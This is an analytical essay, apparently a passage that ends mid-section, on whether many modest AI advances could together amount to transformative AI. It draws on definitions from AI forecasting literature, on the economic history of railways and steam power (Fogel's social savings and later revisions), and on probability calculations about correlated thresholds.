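# Can many modest AI breakthroughs add up to a transformation?

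## What the argument says

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change society usually focus on one event. The most common is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might progress past the human level, describes two familiar outcomes. AGI could radically change the economy, science, politics and culture, or it could be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. In both cases, the size of the change depends on what AGI does once it exists.

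Another argument is that many advances in AI, none of them enough to transform a society alone, could have a very large effect if they came in the same period. Suppose that ten advances each raise a country's output by 3%, which is about what a rich economy adds in a good year. Together they raise output by about 34%, because each gain applies to an output that the others have already raised (1.03 to the tenth power is about 1.34). A forecaster who considered each advance separately would conclude that none of them would transform the economy, and would miss the size of their combined effect.

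This calculation slightly favors the argument because it assumes that all ten advances arrive and that no gain reduces another. Even a 34% increase falls far short of an industrial revolution. At 3% each, it would take 24 advances to double output and 78 to multiply it by ten.

The argument seems to have no canonical text, so the version here is a reconstruction from pieces found across writing on AI forecasting. Stating it requires defining a few terms.

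A *threshold* is a stated level of ability or use that an AI system either has or has not reached, such as translating contracts as accurately as a professional or handling half of a country's customer-service calls. A system that has an ability may not bring the expected benefit when people use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes a randomized trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced open-source programmers worked 19 percent slower with frontier AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had sped them up by 20 percent. The trial dates from 2025, and newer tools may well do better, but the result is still a reason to count abilities and benefits separately.

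A threshold is *moderate* if crossing it, with all else unchanged, would matter but would not transform society. The *aggregate effect* of the thresholds crossed in a period is the difference between the world with all of those crossings and the world with none of them. It may therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of the effects each advance would have had alone.

### How large a change counts as transformative

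Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions of *transformative AI*. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, and he wanted a term that would cover AI systems with enormous effects even if they lacked many human abilities. His rough definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. His detailed definition covers anything that fits at least one of three descriptions:

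- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI, advanced enough to be itself the main driver of such a transition.

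Karnofsky remarked that neither definition strictly implies the other, and the difference matters for the argument from many modest advances. The rough definition suits the argument best, because it concerns the size of the transition and leaves the number of causes open. The descriptions concerning science and AI-centred technology require a leading cause, so a decade in which forty unremarkable AI products together remade the economy could meet the rough definition but neither of these descriptions. The description concerning jobs suits the argument better than those two, since many narrow systems could together cover most of the world's work.

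The definition of transformative AI also sets a very high bar. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, taking it to mean the "4th industrial revolution" of business literature, which is usually something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Muehlhauser added that the industrial revolution's eventual effect may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. By the same reasoning, AI systems could cross the thresholds that matter years before the effect appeared in any statistics.

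The term is still in use. Rosenfeld (2026) used it in *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* to explain his worries to family and friends, and the same funder published the letter. But people use it loosely. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), found definitions ranging from the smaller reorganisation of industries that AI already causes up to Karnofsky's.

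Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels of transformation. All three involve what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even if it had the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life the change reaches) and extremity (how big it is for its time).

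| Level | The change it could bring | Historical analogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly within one domain such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life; a general rise in productivity is a key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
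| Radically transformative AI | Change of the same breadth, extreme enough to alter radically the measures of human progress or to reverse trends that seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for an event the size of electricity, and "radically transformative" for what Karnofsky calls transformative. From here on, "transformative AI" has Karnofsky's meaning. By his definition even an advance the size of electricity falls short, so "moderate" covers a wide range. It would be far easier to argue that ten advances the size of electricity add up to a transformation than that ten the size of the spell-checker do.

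### The four premises

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many moderate thresholds are within reach.
2. AI systems could cross many of them in the same period.
3. The effects combine, instead of overlapping or blocking one another.
4. A forecast of AI's impact should measure the total effect, not the largest single item.

Therefore a very large effect is more likely than the chance of any one transformative threshold suggests.

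The easiest premise to grant is probably that many moderate thresholds are within reach. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing AI systems, with no further technical progress, could bring narrowly transformative change through surveillance or autonomous weapons. Their two candidates for the middle level were training decision-making systems on large stores of recorded data (offline reinforcement learning) and using ordinary language to operate machines, which is now common. But anyone can lengthen a list of thresholds by dividing one advance into several, so the count means little until someone estimates the size of each item.

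Whether AI could cross many thresholds in the same period depends partly on how AI research works. Karnofsky described two possibilities. In one, progress needs a very large number of specialised insights, and advances on many fronts at once are rare. In the other, a few broadly applicable methods bring rapid progress on a wide range of tasks. Writing in 2016, he thought the evidence was compatible with both and with a range of possibilities in between. Most past progress looked specialised to him, but deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) had begun to look general. He thought there was a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs similar in scope to deep learning would be enough for transformative AI. If progress does come from a few general methods, AI should tend to cross many moderate thresholds at around the same time.

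The 3% sum depends on the premise about combination. Multiplying ten gains together assumes that the gains don't overlap and that other steps don't hold them back. But two AI tools, one that drafts contracts and one that fills in standard clauses, may save a lawyer the same hour, so the second adds nothing. Or a tool may design drugs faster while the clinical trials take as long as before.

The last premise is that forecasters should choose a measure of AI's overall impact and ask what changes it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes this approach. He has written that he does not often think about dates for AGI, especially under demanding definitions of it, and prefers to think about transformative AI, or about AI with the economic impact of a simulated human at a given price. The objection is that some single advances may be so large that the others barely affect the total.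 If an AI system that can do all of science unaided would outweigh every other advance combined, a forecaster loses little by watching for that system alone. The total impact is much larger than that of the largest advance only when it is spread over many advances.

The conclusion is also weaker than it first sounds. Let *S* be the event that AI crosses some single threshold that is transformative by itself, and *M* the event that moderate advances together reach the same scale. Then

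P(*S* or *M*) = P(*S*) + P(*M* and not *S*).

The added term cannot be negative, so "more likely" comes almost free to anyone who had considered only *S*. What needs evidence is its size. Take a forecaster who gives *S* a chance of 20%. If moderate advances would add up to a transformation in 15% of the cases where *S* fails, the total rises to 32%, and a forecast that left them out was badly wrong. If they would do so in 1% of those cases, the total is 20.8%, and the argument is correct but hardly worth making. (The percentages are illustrations; no survey or model stands behind them.)

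### Where the pieces come from

Near the end of his essay, Karnofsky raised the idea of progress on many fronts at once. He listed developments other than AI that might transform the world, among them a far deeper command of human biology, extremely cheap and clean energy, radically better manufacturing, and a social science good enough to redesign institutions. He then wrote that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could speed up almost any of these, and possibly "several of these fronts at once". Karnofsky chose these items because he thought them strong candidates for being transformative in principle, so he was describing several large changes arriving together. The present argument also relies on AI to drive progress on many fronts at once, but it supposes that each front advances only part of the way.

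Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that no single technology has clearly caused what they call radical change, and that such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, perhaps interacting with other social factors. They also trace the start of each great revolution to one critical technology, so their reading of history is not entirely settled. They say AI is arguably more a method than a single technology, because it yields a cluster of technologies such as language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. They conclude that a cluster of AI technologies could be transformative, or even radically transformative. They describe how this might look, with many separate AI "services" collectively performing most economically relevant tasks and no human-level system among them. They claim only that this is possible, give no probability for it, and say that judging the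 plausibility of these paths in detail is outside the scope of their article.

A related and more recent paper, *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), argues for building "societies" of specialist systems instead of one ever-larger general model. Such a society might offer many of the benefits people expect from AGI if it covers enough domains, settles conflicts between its specialists and passes structured information among them. These conditions imply that a collection of specialists is not enough and that someone has to connect them. The proposal also differs from the argument about modest breakthroughs because each specialist may be very capable within its own field. These systems are limited by their narrowness, which is only one way an advance can be modest.

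### Two arguments that look similar

Arguments that list many events often rely on a different logic. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two patterns in forecasts of catastrophe that also apply to other forecasts. In a disjunctive model (an *any-one-suffices* argument), each of several conditions would be enough to cause the outcome, so the outcome is at least as probable as the most likely condition. In a conjunctive model (an *all-are-needed* argument), every condition must hold, so the outcome is at most as probable as the least likely condition.

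The argument from many modest advances depends on their combined gain. If each of the ten advances worth 3% has an even chance of arriving, and the chances are treated as independent for simplicity, five arrive on average, for a gain of about 16%. The probability that at least one arrives is 99.9%, but one advance brings only 3%. The probability that all ten arrive is 0.1%, but the argument doesn't require all of them.

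The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that an AI system with general ability in science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. Such a system might have many advantages, including speed and mathematical ability. MIRI thinks any one of them would be enough, even if the system started with none of the others, so a critic has to rebut every advantage on the list.

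Karnofsky's best-known remark about plurality is of the same kind as MIRI's. He wrote that a "large number of possible paths" lead to transformative AI, and that AI could take some of them without reproducing most of what human brains do. This helped support his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Each of his paths leads all the way to transformation, and more paths mean a better chance that one of them is open. His reasoning therefore differs from the similar-sounding argument from many modest advances, which concerns their total effect. If AI got halfway along every path and then stalled, that would be a failure by Karnofsky's reasoning, but the partial advances might still add up to a large effect.

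*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* is an example of an argument in which every step is needed. The essay splits the arrival of AGI into a series of steps and multiplies their probabilities. It gives a 60% chance that the algorithms will exist in time, a 40% chance that there will be a fast enough way to train them, and a 16% chance that running them will be cheap enough to compete with human labour at $25 an hour. The product of these three probabilities is under 4%, and including the remaining steps reduces it to 0.4%.

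Christiano objected that the essay made its case "very unnecessarily conjunctive", because a surplus in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. If algorithms turn out much better than expected, for instance, computers need not become so cheap. He compared the method to putting the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities exceeds its mean at one in 32, on the grounds that each quantity must exceed its own mean, when the right answer is one in two. He withdrew part of his criticism after finding that the essay did discuss algorithms far more efficient than the brain. One of the essay's authors replied that each probability was conditional on the success of the earlier steps. This answers the charge that they had treated linked events as independent, but not the objection about compensation, since a product of conditional probabilities is still the probability that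 every step succeeds. Multiplication is the right method if the outcome requires every step, as AGI under a strict definition may. A large aggregate effect does not require every step, because a disappointing advance in one field does not cancel the gains in the others unless they are linked.

The total can still be large if several advances fail, but the conclusion requires all four premises to be true. The argument therefore mixes the two patterns, as the forum's reference page notes real cases do. Twenty advances spread over a century would satisfy the premise about reach but fail the one about timing. If twenty arrived together but all saved the same hour of the same lawyer's day, they would fail the premise about combination, because the total saved would be only one hour.

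## What makes an advance modest: the test of railways and steam

If we can lengthen the list of moderate thresholds by dividing one advance into several, the premise that many are within reach may be trivially true. The steam engine could be listed as a boiler, a cylinder, a piston, a condenser and valves, though none of these could drive a mill by itself. Similarly, an AI system that could do all of science could be listed as separate programs that read papers, design experiments, format references and so on.

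The requirement that crossing a moderate threshold must matter with all else unchanged partly answers this objection, since it rules out a piston without a cylinder. But some parts of a larger advance are valuable by themselves. Suppose an AI system takes over all of a country's customer-service calls, and a forecaster counts this as fifty advances, each covering another 2% of the calls. Each step is small but useful. However, a single software improvement would probably take a firm through most of the fifty steps, so the forecaster has counted one advance fifty times. The premise must therefore also require that each advance on the list could succeed while others on it failed. Railways and canals meet this condition, since some countries built railways but hardly any canals.

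### Three measures of a contribution

Even with a fair list, "modest" is ambiguous, because there are at least three reasonable ways to measure how much one advance contributed. A forecaster can measure its effect alone, compared with having none of the listed advances. She can measure the loss from removing it while keeping all the others. Or she can average what it adds across every possible order in which the advances could arrive. Economists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

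Suppose two advances, A and B, are each worth 2 percentage points of national income alone and 20 together. If both exist, removing A loses 18 points. A's Shapley value is 10, the average of the 2 points it adds if it arrives first and the 18 it adds if it arrives second. One forecaster can therefore call A modest while another calls it responsible for nearly all of the gain, without either being wrong about the facts.

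Advances can also replace each other, and then the scores run the other way.

| Pair of advances | Each alone | Both together | Loss if one is removed | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Worth more together | 2 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Substitutes | 10 | 11 | 1 | 5.5 |

Of the three measures, only the Shapley value always adds up to the advances' combined value. The pair worth more together has a value of 20, but the effects of each advance alone sum to 4 and the removal losses sum to 36. With substitutes, removing both advances would reduce the total by 11, but the removal losses sum to only 2 because each is measured with the other advance still in place.

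The Shapley value has its own weakness, because dividing an advance into more parts lowers each part's score. Each part of an engine worth 100 scores 10 if the engine is divided into ten necessary parts, but only 1 if it is divided into a hundred. Removing any one part loses the full 100 in both cases. So an item that is worth little alone but would cause a large loss if removed is either a fragment of something larger or an advance on which the others depend. The fifty customer-service steps score 2% on all three measures, so only the condition about succeeding separately excludes them.

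A moderate threshold is defined by the effect of crossing it with all else unchanged, so whether a threshold is moderate depends on when AI crosses it. If the world already has B, "all else unchanged" includes B, and crossing A adds 18. The same threshold could be moderate this year and transformative in ten years. The premise is therefore only that many thresholds would be moderate if AI crossed them in the world as it is now.

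### What the United States would have lost without railways

Economic historians have argued for sixty years about the removal loss for the railway. Until about 1960, most of them regarded it as indispensable to American growth. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, replied that the evidence showed only that railways and the economy had grown together. Nobody disputed that the railways had won the traffic. Boats carried six times as much freight as trains in 1851–52, and trains carried five times as much as boats in 1889. But if two services are close substitutes, a small difference in price is enough to move nearly all the customers from one to the other. The gain to the country depends on how far costs fell, which the volume of traffic does not measure. The same is true of any threshold of use. If AI systems handle half of a country's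 customer-service calls, a forecaster can conclude little from that until she also knows what the calls would have cost without them.

Fogel's measure, the *social saving*, was the difference between what it cost to ship goods in 1890 and what it would have cost to ship the same goods between the same places without railways. In an example from *Social Savings* (Leunig, 2010), if a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. In the terms used here, the social saving is a removal loss, because Fogel hypothetically removed the railways from the American economy of 1890 and left the rivers, canals and wagons in place.

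The economic historian Lance Davis describes the calculation in his review of Fogel's 1964 book on the subject. For long-distance trade, Fogel followed four commodities (wheat, corn, beef and pork) from ten Midwestern markets to cities in the East and South that could not feed themselves. He estimated shipping costs with and without trains for a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes. He added to the price of water transport the costs of lost cargoes, extra loading and unloading, slower journeys, the months when canals froze, and the can capital that published rates left out. The railways' saving came to 0.6% of gross national product (GNP). Fogel proposed to find the cheapest routes by linear programming, a mathematical method for minimising costs, but according to Davis he never solved the problem and used what he assumed the solution would be, which is a flaw in this part of the work.

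Short journeys, from the farm to the nearest market, were harder to cost because the main alternative to rail was the wagon. Pricing every such trip by wagon gives absurd results for remote farms, where haulage could cost more than the crop was worth. So besides estimating transport costs directly, Fogel estimated the value of the land that farmers would have abandoned without railways. The loss on short journeys was 1.8% of GNP, or 2.1% with indirect costs. Adding 0.6% for long-distance trade gives 2.7%, the figure that later economists quote. Fogel also studied the terrain and argued that without railways, another 5,000 miles of canals would have been worth building. With those canals and better roads, the loss on short journeys fell to about 1%. His ceiling for all freight, with no adaptation, was 4.7%.

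Davis restates the result as a delay of about three months. Without railways, Americans would have reached their actual 1 January 1890 income per head by 31 March of that year.

Fogel concluded that no single innovation had been indispensable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1993), announcing his share of that year's prize in economics, summarised his finding as growth from the sum of many specific technical changes rather than a few great innovations. This is close to a historical version of the argument about many modest advances, though by Davis's account Fogel had expected to confirm the importance of the railways.

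However, this conclusion depends heavily on the canals. Fogel calculated that if wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving would have exceeded a third of national income. That figure is certainly too high, since it includes the absurd wagon trips. Railways and canals were therefore substitutes. The railway was worth perhaps 30% of national income in a country without canals and under 5% in a country with them. If these were the only two advances and both figures were right, the railway's Shapley value would be about 17% of national income. Fogel showed that Americans could have managed without railways, but his numbers suggest that they could not have managed without cheap transport.

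The same point applies to the general lesson people took from Fogel's work. Suppose historians tested every innovation of the century in his way and found each one dispensable. The sum of the small losses could still be far below the loss from having none of the innovations, because each test removes one innovation and leaves its substitutes available. Fogel's method therefore cannot show whether the innovations' combined effect was very large or small, even if it finds that no single one was necessary.

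Other countries provide a rough check. Leunig collects estimates that put the saving from railways at around 20–40% of national income on the eve of the First World War in Mexico and Brazil, where railways mostly replaced wagons and mules, against 4.1% for British freight in 1865. Within the United States, Albert Fishlow attributed only 8% of the total saving to the busy trunk lines, which tended to run where good canals already existed. But Leunig also lists 4.6% for Russia, 4.8% for Colombia and 0.5% for China, and the presence or absence of canals does not obviously explain these figures. The estimates also come from different scholars using different assumptions, and Fishlow's and Fogel's differed by a factor of two for the same country and year.

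### Why the estimates grew

Some objections to Fogel's figure imply that it is too high. He priced the same shipments with and without trains, but people buy less transport when it costs more. Under the standard assumption that a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 1%, his agricultural figure falls by 28%, according to Leunig. Fogel knew that his method overstated the saving. He wanted an upper limit because a small one would prove his point.

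Other critics denied that Fogel's estimate was an upper limit. McClelland (1968), in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History*, argued that the calculations of Fogel and Fishlow bore no direct relation to what they claimed to measure. He complained, among other things, that Fogel used freight prices where he needed costs, and that he assumed canals could have carried the railways' traffic at no higher cost per ton, when congestion might have raised the cost or larger boats lowered it. Paul David objected in 1969 that cheap transport lets other industries grow, and that if their costs fall as they grow, they pass on a further gain that social savings leave out. He thought the true benefit might be ten times Fogel's estimate, though he named no such industries. One example, Leunig suggests, is the mail-order firm Sears, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages and which could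 hardly have reached its customers by canal.

It took decades for anyone to put firm numbers on effects of this kind. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, built a database of the transport network and calculated the "market access" of each American county, a measure of how cheaply it could trade with all the others. This let them count the effect of a new line on counties hundreds of miles away. Farmland gained value where access improved, and they estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the total value of farmland by 60%. New canals and better roads would have recovered little of the loss. The annual loss still comes to only 3.2% of GNP, slightly above Fogel's 2.7%, because land was a limited part of the economy.

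The large revision came from *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024), which used census records of manufacturing and dropped the earlier studies' assumption that the economy was perfectly efficient. In such an economy, an extra dollar spent on materials, labour or capital produces exactly one dollar of extra output, so expanding a factory brings society no net gain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that American manufacturers typically got about $1.20 to $1.33 of output for the extra dollar. Firms were too small, perhaps because they could not borrow or because they kept prices high. Railways made it worthwhile for factories to expand even though this inefficiency remained, and each extra dollar the factories spent then produced more than a dollar of output.

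The size of the effect depends on what would have happened to the population. Hornbeck and Rotemberg define national productivity as the value of everything produced minus the cost of producing it. If the United States of 1890 had kept all its people but lost its railways, this total would have been 5.5% lower, in addition to Fogel's 2.7% for more expensive transport. If people could have stayed away or left until those who remained were as well off as before, the total would have been 26.7% lower. They think the truth lies between these cases. One of their intermediate scenarios removes the foreign-born and their American-born children, about a third of the population, and gives a loss of 14%.

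The 26.7% figure equals about 12 years of manufacturing productivity growth at the time, compared with Davis's delay of three months. The two delays are not quite comparable, because Davis refers to income per head. The 26.7% scenario assumes that the average worker loses nothing, and the country is poorer mainly because it has 66% fewer people, many of whom would presumably have been living in Europe. With the population held fixed, the total falls by only 5.5%, but workers' real wages fall by almost a third in the model. Whether railways count as a modest advance therefore depends on whether the measure is the size of the economy or workers' living standards.

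These results also depend on Hornbeck and Rotemberg's assumption that farming was as inefficient as manufacturing, where they measured inefficiency. Without that assumption, the 26.7% falls to 16.5%, and with no inefficiency anywhere, the additional loss is zero. Still, the basic criticism of Fogel looks right. The railway was worth more than the freight bills showed because it expanded activities they did not record.

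Even the highest of these estimates puts the railway far below Karnofsky's bar for a transformation. An economy that recovers from a 26.7% loss grows by 36%, about the same as the ten 3% gains described earlier combined, whereas the industrial revolution multiplied incomes many times over. So the premise has at least one real example. The railway reorganised a continent and could have failed separately from the other advances of its time, but its contribution was still moderate as a share of national output.

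### Steam, and technologies that start small

The estimates for steam power are even smaller, at least for its early decades. In a 1978 study that Leunig describes, G. N. von Tunzelmann put the social saving of all British steam engines in 1800 at about 0.2% of national income. James Watt's improvements accounted for roughly half of that. Nicholas Crafts (2004) also found that steam added little to British growth before about 1830. He used growth accounting, which credits a technology with everything its machines and their rising efficiency contributed. Leunig explains that this method always gives a higher figure than social savings, because it treats the money and labour spent on the new machines as if they would otherwise have lain idle. Since Crafts found a small contribution even with this method, steam's early effect on growth probably was small.

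Leunig compares von Tunzelmann's figure with one for turnpikes, the toll roads that local trusts maintained in eighteenth-century England. Turnpikes were worth at least 1.65% of national income in 1815, about eight times as much as the steam engine in 1800. He finds the comparison hard to believe, but the different dates explain part of the gap. In 1800 Watt's engines supplied only 12,000 horsepower, and a mill owner could usually find a river to use instead. As the number of engines grew, the good sites for water wheels ran out, and the remaining alternatives, wind and animals, cost much more. The removal loss for steam must have risen steeply during the nineteenth century, partly because the engines improved and partly because the substitutes could no longer meet the demand for power.

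Economists call technologies that follow this pattern, such as steam, electricity and the computer, *general purpose technologies*. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt a definition in which such a technology starts with much room for improvement and eventually comes to be widely used, for many purposes, with many effects beyond its own sector. They add that productivity gains often appear only after people have made many other inventions to go with it. At the start, then, a general purpose technology contributes little by any measure. In 1800, the steam engine could fairly have been called a modest advance, smaller than toll roads.

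Many economists think AI is itself a general purpose technology. If they are right, the slicing objection becomes more serious, because forty AI products that together remade an economy might be forty uses of one invention, and a historian would then credit a single great technology. But the electric light, the telephone and the electric motor all depended on electricity, and each still needed its own inventors and could have failed commercially while the others succeeded. Whether electricity counts as one advance or thirty is partly a matter of convention. The useful fact for a forecaster is whether the uses could fail separately, because that determines how much she learns when one fails.

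A modest advance can matter without being an early stage of something larger. Between 1909 and 1916, Ford's production line helped cut the price of a Model T from $960 to $360. Leunig multiplies the saving per car, after inflation, by the 577,036 cars Ford sold in 1916, and gets $453 million, about 1% of American national income. This gain came from one firm changing how it made one product over seven years. Ten changes of that size within a decade would have raised output by about 10%, though they would not have been a revolution.

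### A cluster or a critical technology

If the railway and the early steam engine were each modest advances, the industrial revolution looks like a good precedent for a transformation made up of such advances. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone favour this reading. They reproduce a list, based on the work of the economist Robert Ayres, of five technological transformations since 1770, each with its own cluster of technologies. The first is the change from water power to coal between 1770 and 1800, and the second is the spread of steam to textiles and railways between 1825 and 1850. Ayres treats these two as the first industrial revolution.

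They trace the start of the industrial revolution to a critical technology, steam power, just as they trace the start of the agricultural revolution to the domestication of plants. But they concede that historians disagree about how much the steam engine mattered by itself.

The same advances can be both a cluster of minor technologies and dependent on a critical one, if the two descriptions use different measures. In the pair worth 2 alone and 20 together, a historian who measures each advance alone would call both minor, but one who asks what would have happened without A would call it critical, because nearly all the value would disappear. Steam could have been minor in 1800 and still have been the advance that factories, railways and steamships later depended on.

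The claim that steam drove the start of the industrial revolution fits the numbers poorly. If it had, steam should have been contributing a good deal by 1800, some decades later, but von Tunzelmann's figure is only 0.2%. Either the early revolution depended mostly on other things, such as better roads and machines that water could drive, or steam mattered early on in ways that social savings miss. The second is a real possibility because, as Leunig notes, the method does not measure changes in the structure of an economy, such as the movement of workers from farms to factories. That movement is mainly what the phrase "industrial revolution" refers to. Judged by the output figures alone, though, the cluster reading fits the years before 1830 better. The case for steam as a critical technology is much stronger for the later period, when water power could no longer have replaced the engines.

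Whether a cluster of advances has one indispensable member or consists of equals affects how to forecast it. If everything depends on one advance, a forecaster who watches it closely and ignores the rest will not go far wrong, and the advances that look modest are modest only until it arrives. The railway estimates suggest that transport was closer to a cluster of equals, since canals and trains could substitute for each other. The industrial revolution probably contained both kinds of cluster, but nobody has measured the proportions.

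The Shapley value of one advance among ten is hard to calculate because it requires the value of every combination of the ten, and there are 1,024 of them. Only one of those combinations actually happened. To estimate a second, an economy without railways, Fogel had to assume 5,000 miles of hypothetical canals, and his successors still dispute the estimate. For AI systems that do not yet exist, forecasters have no observed combination to work from.

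### The clusters nobody remembers

If the industrial revolution came from many advances that were each moderate at the time, then moderate advances can add up to a transformation. But the industrial revolution is a bad guide to how often this happens, since people study it because it succeeded.

Ayres's list already includes some less impressive cases. Its third cluster contains electricity and the internal combustion engine, which fall short of Karnofsky's bar. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone see no sign that the synthetic materials and electronics of 1930–1950, or the computers and telecommunications since 1980, have matched the industrial revolution either. They also mention "efflorescences", earlier bursts of growth that did not become self-sustaining as the industrial revolution did. If the first two clusters on Ayres's list count as one event, one in four reached the scale of a revolution.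 But all four were important enough for an economist to list, and the list may omit clusters that came to little. If, purely for illustration, there were twenty more that looked promising in their day and came to little, the rate would be one in 24.

Selection can also work in favour of the premise. Scholars chose to measure railways and steam because everyone believed they had changed the world. If even these score in the single digits on some reasonable measures, less celebrated inventions should usually score lower, and moderate advances should be the norm. This argument should not be pushed too far, because toll roads outscored the steam engine, which shows that fame is an unreliable guide to size.

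To estimate how often clusters of inventions lead to revolutions, someone would have to start with clusters that people had identified before the outcome was known and count how many did. Researchers who study long waves of growth, on whose work Ayres's list draws, instead start with periods of rapid growth and look for the technologies behind them.

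## The chance that many thresholds are crossed by the same date

The railway was a single moderate advance that mattered a great deal, but the second premise requires AI systems to cross many moderate thresholds in the same period. How likely that is depends on the chance of each crossing and on whether the crossings tend to succeed or fail together. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the second factor matters.

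Suppose there are ten moderate thresholds, and AI has a 30% chance of crossing each of them by some date. Suppose also that they are independent, so that news of one crossing gives no reason to change the estimate for any other. The number of crossings then follows the binomial distribution. With *n* thresholds, each with probability *p*, the chance that AI crosses exactly *k* of them is

P(*X* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

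where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. There are 120 ways to choose seven thresholds from ten. The chance that AI crosses one particular set of seven and misses the other three is 0.3⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.0075%, so the chance of exactly seven crossings is 0.9%. Adding the chances of eight, nine and ten gives 1.1% for seven or more. The chance of at least one crossing is 97.2%, and the chance of all ten is about 6 in a million.

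On these assumptions, AI will almost certainly cross at least one threshold and will probably cross about three. The chance that it crosses seven is almost negligible.

### One cause behind ten thresholds

Independence is an odd assumption for AI, because cheaper computing power or a better training method would make most of the ten thresholds easier to cross, and a collapse in investment would make most of them harder. Suppose there is a 25% chance that progress is fast, in which case each threshold has a 75% chance of being crossed by the date. Otherwise progress is slow and each has a 15% chance. Each threshold's overall chance is still 30%, so someone who studied only one of them would notice no difference.

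But the chance of seven or more crossings rises to 19.4%, about 18 times as high as before, and nearly all of that comes from the fast case. The chance of at least one crossing falls to 85.2%, because if progress is slow, there is a 20% chance that AI crosses no thresholds.

The size of the change depends on how strong the common cause is. In the table, progress has a 25% chance of being fast in every row except the last, which shows the limiting case where either all ten thresholds are crossed by the date or none are.

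| Chance of each threshold if progress is fast / slow | Chance of another, given one crossing | Seven or more | At least one | All ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% / 30% (independent) | 30% | 1.1% | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
| 45% / 25% | 32.5% | 2.8% | 95.7% | 0.009% |
| 60% / 20% | 40% | 9.6% | 91.9% | 0.15% |
| 75% / 15% | 52.5% | 19.4% | 85.2% | 1.4% |
| AI crosses all ten or none | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

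A common cause therefore strengthens the argument from many modest advances and weakens arguments that any one advance would be enough. Among ten independent routes, some route will probably work, because the failure of one is no reason to doubt the rest, but routes that all depend on the same cause may fail together. A forecaster who claims that AI has so many separate routes to success that one is bound to work cannot also claim that a few general methods will carry it across most thresholds at once. She has to use the same view of how closely the thresholds are linked in both arguments.

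The common cause leaves the expected number of crossings at three in every row. It spreads the outcomes out, which makes a transformation more likely only if one requires many more crossings than the average. If five of the ten thresholds were enough, the strong common cause (75% / 15%) would raise the chance of a transformation from 15.0% to 25.2%. If four were enough, it would lower the chance from 35.0% to 28.7%. The argument that three or four modest advances are enough is therefore stronger if the thresholds are independent.

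The common cause matters even more when the list is longer. If there are 100 thresholds with the same probabilities and they are independent, the chance of crossing at least 70 is less than one in a trillion. With the strong common cause, it is about 22%, slightly higher than for seven out of ten. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the 25% chance that progress is fast, and refining the estimates for individual thresholds would hardly change the result.

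A common cause also makes early results more informative. Under the strong common cause, learning that AI has crossed one threshold raises the chance that progress is fast from 25% to 62.5%. After three crossings, the chance of crossing a fourth threshold rises from its initial 30% to 74%. Researchers can measure how closely real AI abilities move together, and the table suggests that even a modest link would matter. In the 60% / 20% case, one crossing raises the chance of another by only ten percentage points, but seven or more crossings are nine times as likely as under independence.

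### Ten steps that multiply to 0.4%

Ignoring common causes can also make a single large event look far too unlikely. Critics say this happened in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which put the chance at 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between roughly 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI already at work on a large scale, for at most $25 an hour.

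Their method is to list events that are each necessary for the outcome and that together guarantee it. They then estimate the chance of each event on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*)

This formula holds for any events, however closely linked, so multiplying is not a mistake in itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also ran the calculation for 2100.

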